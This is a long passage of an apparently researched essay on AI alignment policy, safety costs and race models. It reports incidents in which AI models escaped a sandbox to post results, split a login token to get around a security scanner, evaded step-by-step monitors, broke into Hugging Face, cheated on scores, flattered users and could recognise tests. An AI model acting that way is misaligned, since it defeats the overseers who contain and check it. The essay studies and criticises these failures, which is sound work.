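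Developers learned from early failures that did little harm. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and within days the chatbot had threatened users and told a journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft found that it behaved worst in long conversations, and limited conversations to five exchanges.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it excessively flattering. The model praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began restoring the old version three days later and published an explanation. In training, it had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of flattery. The model had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that it was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test and trial results. It had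 no test for flattery at the time and added one afterwards.

Iterative deployment worked as intended here, although very many people used the flattering model before it was corrected. It worked because the fault was obvious, OpenAI could reverse the change, and the model did nothing to hide the fault. Testers had been uneasy about the model, so OpenAI could also have caught the problem before release.

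Later failures appeared inside OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In an internal evaluation, the model found a better way to train a small language model. It had been told to post results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but submissions to the public benchmark it was working on were supposed to go on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted its result on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them.

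In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when it ran its code. It explicitly wrote that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Each step might have looked acceptable to a monitor that checked one action at a time.

OpenAI paused internal use, turned the incidents into tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This seems generous, because one of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if the command had not timed out first.

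OpenAI published this account on 20 July, a week after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Fixing the safeguards in one setting had not protected another. According to New York Times reporting in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, two employees had told executives months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep to the release schedule. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company takes all such concerns seriously. Iterative deployment can't correct much if executives don't act on problems their staff have already noticed.

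Developers can also act on faults before release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI did so because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more prone to push ahead without permission.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

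If AI progress speeds up, developers will have to find and fix faults faster too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do part of this work for ten faults that researchers can already measure. These included deception, flattery, inventing facts, and giving in to "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's refusal to help with something harmful.

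For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it to a shared forum before trying again. Agents never saw the test questions and could not train the small model on a stronger model's answers.

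A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. For each fault, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five tests, so that a method could not get a high combined score by doing well on only one. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two of three tests and none of it on the third gets a combined score of zero, although its ordinary average is 53%. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's abilities in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

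Anthropic, where Chen and Kirchner did the work, reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. On all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had not known about. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, the improvement did not generalise when agents trained against only one test, so the result depends on having several good tests of the same fault.

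Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea every time, but Chen and colleagues acknowledged two problems with the comparison. The humans had up to eight hours and could not test their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy attempts and therefore partly lucky.

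Another experiment is closer to what developers hope to do with future systems. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So a weaker model can help align a stronger one, at least when the difference is small. The two models were only 2 points apart on Epoch AI's capability index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

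The study provides little evidence about faults that nobody knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive much more reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they warned that some faults may appear only over days of work, which would make each experiment slow. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model, hoping for a luckier score. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better.

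Much alignment research has no such scores. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) point out that somebody eventually has to decide whether all the evidence together shows that the next system is safe. People are bad at this kind of judgement, and training AIs to do research that people approve of would teach them to make mistakes that people don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues think a developer could therefore trust a dangerous system even if no AI was trying to deceive anyone.

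Suppose three safety tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all three will pass it 0.1% of the time. If all three have the same blind spot, they will pass it 10% of the time, so a developer who wrongly assumes independence will underestimate the risk a hundredfold. When many copies of one AI do research, they are especially likely to share blind spots.

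Science normally corrects such errors over time. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and later experiments and theory showed they were wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, because they may learn that a safety assessment was overconfident only when a misaligned AI is released.

The automated researchers might also be scheming, that is, secretly pursuing aims of their own. According to *Can we safely automate alignment research*, automated researchers could do a huge amount of work on detecting and preventing scheming, but the analysis changes if they might be scheming themselves.

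### Why practice may not be enough

Yudkowsky had made a more general version of this argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He wrote that developers must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. As in 2013, he doubted that results from safe conditions would carry over to such a system, partly because some problems may not appear earlier. For example, developers can't observe how an AI acts when it has a real chance to overpower them until it has that chance.

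Christiano replied the same month that Yudkowsky often blurred two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can learn nothing useful from experiments and failures before it. Christiano accepted the first claim but thought people could learn a great deal beforehand. The record since then supports him. Models have flattered, cheated and hidden evidence while they were too weak to do irreparable damage, and developers have reduced some of these faults. Yudkowsky's worry about the first critical try remains, because success on weaker systems is only indirect evidence of how that try will go.

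Yudkowsky and Soares built their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) partly around the step from the time before an AI could kill everyone to the time after, which they compare to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground as much as they like, but if it fails in space, they usually can't reach it for repairs. Many probes have failed even though their makers understood the physics and every part of the machine. AI developers don't have that understanding, because they train their systems instead of designing them piece by piece. The comparison is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but a weaker argument that success is hopeless, since tests on the ground are a large part of why other probes worked.

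Tests become less informative when models recognise them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models transcripts of both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges and 50% for guessing.

A model's recognising a test makes the result less reliable only if the model then behaves differently. If a model has a 50% probability of being misaligned, and a misaligned model would have a 1% chance of revealing its misalignment in each test, passing 500 tests lowers that probability to about 0.7%. But if a misaligned model would recognise 80% of the tests and behave perfectly in those, only the other 100 provide any information, and passing all 500 lowers the probability only to about 27%. An AI waiting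 for the treacherous turn would have good reason to behave this way.

Iterative deployment also assumes that developers release a system to the public in small steps. By 2026 developers were using their most capable models to write code and run experiments for months before release, so the first serious failure could happen before any customer had seen the system. OpenAI's long-running model escaped its sandbox during this kind of internal use.

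The developers' plans contain partial replies. OpenAI now treats internal use as a deployment, with limited access and close monitoring. DeepMind's second set of defences is meant to work even if a model is misaligned, which helps if tests have missed something. For superintelligence, OpenAI's 2025 statement relied on the hope that more intelligent AI would help align itself, which the company admitted nobody had proven. None of these replies removes the first critical try, but they are reasons to think that developers can reach it better prepared.

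### Safety cases before training

The failures of 2026 led OpenAI to restore part of the old requirement. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), the company wrote that structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, "should be required" before developers continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Operators of other hazardous technologies, such as nuclear power stations, already write safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about using them for advanced AI as still "nascent".

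AISI had already defined safety cases to cover training as well as deployment. The change matters because people used to ask what a finished system might do after release, but the agents at Hugging Face had done their damage during an evaluation.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the proposed measures. Developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find holes, and keep records that nobody can alter. They would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block further work if the rate passed a set limit. Automated graders would not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader punished bad intentions there, the model might learn to leave them out while still misbehaving, and its overseers would lose their best warning. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*,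 several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run.

This is much less than MIRI asked for. In its own sketches of safety cases, Anthropic called a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety "probably infeasible" and aimed for a checkable argument, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration. Its guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, and the managers who could veto a run would all work for the company conducting it. Even so, thezvi thought fully implementing the guidelines would be a vast improvement, though perhaps not enough.

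By 18 November OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. Alignment was still unsolved and the company could not yet fully rely on it to prevent harm, so during research it relied heavily on the older approach of confinement, using sandboxes without live internet access.

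On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all developers show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would depend on whether developers could still reliably monitor their models. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that "surrenders humanity's control ...", according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

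They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive words in a text, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published. A threshold based on perplexity alone could therefore let through the kind of model that escaped its sandbox in 2026.

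### Before deployment, before AGI, before superintelligence

People were right to drop the demand that alignment be solved before any deployment. Chatbots that threatened or flattered their users did limited harm, and developers learned things from them that they had missed in the laboratory. The demand's underlying worry about irreversible damage was sound, and it now applies to training and internal use as well as to release. Requiring a safety case at each stage addresses that worry better than keeping every system off the market.

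Whether alignment should be solved before AGI remains unsettled. People dropped this requirement because they expected to learn from weaker systems first, and they have learned to correct faults they can see and measure. But models are getting better at recognising tests and working around restrictions. Gradual progress alone does not make it safe to continue. Developers need positive evidence at each step that they could detect and reverse the next failure, a principle OpenAI had accepted by late 2026.

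Nobody has refuted the argument that alignment must be solved before superintelligence. DeepMind left the problem for later, and Altman and Brockman came close to conceding the point. The signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence had already come close by calling for a ban until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely. The expected route to a solution has changed, however. MIRI looked for one in mathematics, while developers expect to find it through experiments on weaker systems, with AI doing much of the work. If that fails, they will need to notice before they build superintelligence, because according to the argument they could not correct it afterwards.

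## Race models in which safety is a handicap, 2009–2019

A developer that gathers evidence of safety before every step may lose to one that doesn't. Early writers on AI risk took this problem seriously because they thought that caution would make a team slower or its system weaker, and that the first team to finish would gain an enormous advantage.

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Shulman compared controls on AI with efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Some people wanted regulation to slow AI down, while others replied that it would fail because countries would compete. A year later, Yudkowsky and colleagues, including Shulman, cited the paper in support of their warning that the least careful competitor might win an arms race.

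Shulman and Armstrong (2011) explained why a short lead could matter so much. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so rivals can be years apart. If an intelligence explosion made research 100 times faster, a country six months behind would soon be 50 years of ordinary progress behind, and the leader might be able to disarm its rival safely.

Shulman and Armstrong also described how speed could conflict with safety. An AI that runs very fast, or in many copies, gets more research done, but people can't supervise it in detail. To make decisions at that speed, it would also need very general methods, which would make its behaviour harder to predict. They concluded that the countries with the most optimistic or cavalier view of the risk were more likely to take the lead.

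### *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the argument into a small mathematical model. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI works is the winning team's s; otherwise, it causes a disaster.

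A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. The team doesn't mind who succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team chooses s = µ/(en), or complete safety (s = 1) if the formula gives more than 1.

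With two teams, and µ and e both equal to 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. If both teams start at 0.6 and one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Each extra win is worth 0.6 to it, so it gains 0.006. But its AI is also 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. Because the gain is larger than the loss, both teams keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the two are equal.

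The cuts help neither team. Each still wins half the time, but has only a 25% chance of building an AI that works, compared with 50% if both had kept to complete safety.

### More teams, more hostility and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

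| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, because each has less chance of winning and so less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. But more teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

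Less hostility always makes the race safer. The first case in the table assumes extreme hostility, since few people would consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster that might kill everyone. Halving the hostility removes the risk completely if nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, but some risk remains if they do.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams have more reason to cut safety when they know how close the race is. Suppose two hostile teams both know that one of them is ahead by 0.3. To stay ahead, the leader must limit its safety level to 0.3, because at any higher level its rival could overtake it by dropping nearly all its own precautions. When µ is 1, the average gap between two teams is a third, so the average safety level is also a third.

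In all three versions the most capable team wins, but competition makes every team less careful than it would like to be. To get the result the 2010 paper warned about, a careless team beating a careful one, we have to add a team that ignores the danger. If that team takes no precautions and its rival stays at 0.5, the reckless team wins seven races out of eight.

### When safety also improves the product

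The danger arises because the model subtracts s from c, so every precaution slows a team down, even one that is useful for other purposes. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, one reader objected that teams would need at least some kinds of safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. Garfinkel's cleaning robot is an example, since it can't clean well until its developers convey what people want from a clean house.

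Suppose that in the two-team case, safety work up to a level of 0.7 improves the product enough to raise a team's score, and only work beyond that lowers it as before. Neither team would stop below 0.7, since that would make it less likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. Both would stop at 0.7, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 30%.

But if safety work improved the product only up to a level of 0.3, the chance of disaster would still be 50%, because the teams were already choosing a level of 0.5 despite the handicap. To reduce the danger, the work that improves the product has to include precautions that competition would otherwise make teams skip.

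Holden Karnofsky later gave a reason to doubt that the market would take care of safety. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, describes a scenario in which companies train customer-service AIs not to insult people or give false information. Complaints become rarer, and some people announce that the market has solved the problem. Karnofsky thought such training might remove only the faults people notice, and might teach more capable AIs to avoid getting caught.

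### The alignment tax

Paul Christiano discussed the cost of safety as an alignment tax, which developers can pay in time or performance as well as money. For two systems that perform equally well, a simple formula is:

alignment tax = (cost of the aligned system − cost of the unaligned system) / cost of the unaligned system

If an unaligned system costs $100 million and an equally good aligned one costs $120 million, the alignment tax is 20%. The tax can also be measured in development time. If safety work pays for itself, the tax is zero or negative, and nobody has a commercial reason to skip it. At the other extreme, which LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* calls "max tax", aligning a system destroys all its usefulness, however much is spent.

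Yudkowsky (2017) expected a heavy alignment tax. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, he argued that alignment takes extra code and testing and prevents a team from always doing things the fastest way. A copy of the page on the Alignment Forum compares a project that cuts every possible corner with one that hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25%. The careful project needs at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. If the careless project takes three years, the careful one takes at least four and a half. This was far more pessimistic than the extra tenth he had allowed for in 2001. Researchers have since measured the tax for some kinds of safety training, but his 2017 figure was a judgement about systems that nobody knew how to build.

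Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by making existing algorithms easier to align or speeding up work on algorithms that are already easy to align.

Reducing the tax can greatly lower the risk of disaster in the race model. If each unit of safety lowers a team's score by t units instead of 1, the equilibrium safety level for teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, becomes s = µ/(ent). In the two-team case, the chance of disaster is 75% when t is 2, 50% when t is 1, and zero when t is 0.5. A tax that is harmless in one race can therefore make disaster likely in another where the teams are closer in capability or more hostile.

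### Markets, liability and regulation

Drug companies also compete intensely and profit from getting to market early, yet they don't all cut safety to the minimum. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, thought the most plausible explanation was that drug companies bear more of the cost when their products harm people. Customers avoid dangerous products or pay less for them, victims sue, and regulators impose fines or forbid sales.

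Askell and colleagues thought these incentives applied to AI companies too, but more weakly. Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it, and most can't judge a complex AI system any better than they can judge the software in an aeroplane. The developer may not be able to judge it either, and an overconfident company will spend too little on precautions. A company also has less reason to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers, such as pedestrians hit by a car with faulty brakes. Courts can make it pay for such harm, but only up to what it can afford, which is far less than the cost of a global catastrophe. Regulators need to understand the technology, and companies may move abroad to avoid them.

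The speed of progress also matters. If one company suddenly gains a lead equivalent to ten years of progress, it could seize resources or undermine its competitors before customers or courts could respond. Askell and colleagues thought that markets and liability might then do little for safety, and that even continuous progress could be too fast for either to work. The 2013 race model has a single finish and no customers along the way, so it describes a sudden jump much better than years of competing products.

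Askell and colleagues also questioned how much coming first is worth. A company that enters a market late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some economists think this is often the better position. The paper did not predict which would be true of AI, but analysed the more pessimistic case, in which coming first brings at least a moderate advantage.

Companies may all prefer a safer race but be unable to trust one another. Suppose two companies get 10 each if both are careful and 4 each if both cut corners. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and its rival gets 12. If a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, it expects 10p from being careful and 12p + 4(1 − p), or 8p + 4, from cutting corners. Cutting corners is better for any p. But if a regulator fines companies 3 for cutting corners, the expected payoff from cutting corners falls to 8p + 1, and being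 careful is better whenever p is above one half.

Askell and colleagues therefore treated trust and incentives as things people could change. For example, companies could share safety research and let outsiders inspect more of their work. This need not contradict the 2013 finding by Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because that finding concerned knowledge of capability. In practice, though, an inspection could easily reveal both a company's precautions and its capability. Evidence that a rival is taking precautions can make a company more willing to take them too, but evidence that the rival is about to overtake it may make it less willing.

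### What to do if safety is expensive

People who expected safety to slow a project down considerably had good reason to want few projects. In the worked example, five teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, have an 80% chance of disaster, and merging them into two lowers it to 50%, so Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging groups to merge. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* pointed out that governments might find it difficult to force mergers, since private developers could go underground or move to a safe haven. Shulman and Armstrong had also warned in 2011 that checking compliance with a treaty would require very intrusive monitoring, because AI research needed only skilled people and computers. The later growth of data centres made monitoring easier than they expected.

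It also made sense to favour a careful leader with a long lead. Between two hostile teams that know each other's capability, a leader who is 0.3 ahead can adopt a safety level of 0.3 without falling behind, and one who is 0.9 ahead can adopt 0.9. OpenAI (2018) promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. This would have lengthened the project's lead and left one fewer competitor, but OpenAI would have had to decide that a rival deserved its help.

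A long lead can also make the race worse. Shulman and Armstrong expected countries to push their own research harder if they distrusted a rival with so much power. A plan to put one careful developer far ahead could therefore make everyone else more hostile, and in the 2013 model, more hostility leads developers to take fewer precautions.

Safety methods that are less of a handicap avoid this problem. A team that finds one can publish it, and its rivals can use it without trusting the team or giving up their place in the race. If the handicap is small enough, even developers who care only about winning have little reason to refuse the method. It still has to work against the dangers that matter, and one that removes only visible faults could encourage developers to go faster.

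## What safety has cost developers in practice, 2022–2026

In 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic published experiments in which safety work looked like an advantage, because a method for aligning language models also made them better products.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so it often extended a request instead of answering it. When someone asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with three more ideas for stories. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions, in three steps.

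1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and did this for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score.
3. The first model answered about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

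If two answers' scores differ by d, the predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 50% for equal scores and about 73% for a difference of 1. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), suits qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to define, such as helpfulness.

The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3. When the tuned model was as large as GPT-3, they preferred its answers 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, the tuned models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

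The alignment tax on these requests was negative by Christiano's definition, because an aligned model did better than the unaligned model, which had over 100 times as many parameters. Tuning the largest model took 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's original training.

The tuned model did worse than GPT-3 on two reading tests, a test of common sense and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by mixing some ordinary text prediction into the last step of training, though the model still lagged on the reading tests and translation. Customers had little reason to mind, since about 57% of their requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which such tests hardly measure.

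In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic applied RLHF to models of different sizes. Small models then did worse on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on tests without worked examples and as well as before on tests with them. RLHF also improved the programming of models that already specialised in code.

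Bai and colleagues thought part of the explanation was that larger models forget less of their earlier training when developers train them on something new. They warned that studying only small models could lead to the wrong conclusion about alignment. An earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), had found that modest alignment measures did not harm large models.

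### Helpfulness, refusal and restraint

These results seemed to overturn the assumption that safety is a handicap, but people use "safety" to mean at least three things: making a model helpful and polite, training it to refuse dangerous requests, and restraint, which means holding a system back or halting work on it until its developers know it is safe enough.

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT mostly to be helpful and did not train it to be harmless. When told to write something toxic, it produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The experiment showed that people prefer a model that does what they ask. This finding is compatible with the concern of early writers, who worried mostly that restraint would slow a team down in a race.

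Bai and colleagues trained their models to refuse harmful requests and found that this conflicted with helpfulness. Their contractors tried to get harmful answers out of the models and marked the more harmful answer in each pair. A reward model trained mainly on these choices did much worse than chance at judging helpfulness, and one trained mainly for helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harm. The goals conflict because "I can't help with that" is the safest answer to almost any question but also one of the least useful. Training on both kinds of data worked reasonably well, and larger models handled the mixture better.

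### What refusal costs a reasoning model

The conflict came back with reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, an open model that other researchers had trained to reason, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. They used two versions of this safety data, one with a short, fixed line of thought before a flat refusal, and another, from a collection called SafeChain, with long reasoning before each answer. They measured accuracy on competition mathematics, other mathematics problems and graduate-level science, and counted harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

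| Stage of training | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model lost more ability than it had gained from learning to reason. Its score on competition mathematics fell from 40% to 13%. Training on SafeChain lowered the score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers almost a third of the time.

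These are large losses, but the training was crude. The model went through the same 1,000 examples five times, which took about ten minutes with the short refusals, and it may simply have learned to stop thinking. Some of the harm was also mild. One test question, for example, asked for a Spanish swear word. With another model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered the science score by 8 points while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since LIMO32B didn't become safer, improved safety can't have caused its lower score.

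A third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, lost only 1 point on the science test after training on SafeChain. A larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, so Huang and colleagues guessed that safety data does less damage when it resembles the model's own way of reasoning. But harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so the small loss may also reflect how little the training changed the model's behavior.

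*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports the guess. Its method rewrites existing safety data to fit the model being trained. Compared with ordinary training, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% with the short refusals and by 21.2% with another safety dataset, while the models stayed about as safe. Models lost more reasoning ability when the data fit them less well.

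Others changed the training itself. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a method that first teaches a model to reason about safety, then trains it on moderately difficult examples using reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The method aims to preserve general ability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the pretraining data and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), earlier remedies had reduced the loss but not quite eliminated it.

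Developers can also filter a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself, so the safeguard can't make it worse at mathematics, for example. Anthropic did this for questions about chemical and biological weapons, using separate programs that block dangerous content. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company wrote that it had been able to put these safeguards in place on its own and "at reasonable costs", but it gave no figure. Filters can also block legitimate questions, such as one from a biologist.

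### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Better training data can reduce the drawbacks of refusal, but not the time a developer loses by waiting. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached certain levels of capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this included a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them.

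Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, explaining that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. Slower studies ended after more powerful models had appeared. Governments had done less than Anthropic hoped, and some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to introduce. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

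In the new policy, Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The institute gave a very similar warning in 2010 about the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed, and Anthropic, a leading developer, now used the argument as a reason to withdraw a promise.

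Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge because of a disadvantage it expected but had not yet experienced. Its own experience also counts somewhat against the argument. Within months of the 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones, which suggests that one developer's restraint can influence others. But a developer gives up much less by publishing a policy than by stopping work, and rivals who copied the policy might not have copied a pause.

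Anthropic replaced the pledge with nonbinding public safety goals and a promise to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also listed the measures it thought the whole industry should take, separately from those it would take alone.

### OpenAI pauses twice

Less than six months later, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped certain training of its most advanced models for two weeks without waiting for anyone else to do the same. It held back some larger runs for longer, but other research continued. It also slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such a concern.

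OpenAI also took on a continuing expense when it began to monitor training and testing in which its strongest models use tools. It told staff to pause the training or testing if they could not dismiss an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company said it would not bill customers for this, while Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

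The second pause began after a research model got limited internet access on 20 September. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Its most advanced models now train on stored copies of web pages, without live internet access, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. If stored pages prepare models poorly for the live web, this restriction could set OpenAI back more than either pause did.

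The pause may not have been long enough. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

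OpenAI then gave up the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety standards. This sacrifice was different because OpenAI had already paid to develop a product it could no longer sell. It has not published what the decision cost. It could still sell other models, and in October it introduced GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for routine office work.

OpenAI's two pauses totaled about 25 days, far less than the extra time Yudkowsky had expected a careful project to need. A complete halt of 25 days would have set OpenAI back about one point on Epoch AI's index, assuming capabilities would otherwise have kept rising at their recent rate. This estimate is rough, because some work continued and some of the largest runs waited longer.

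### Revenue during the pauses

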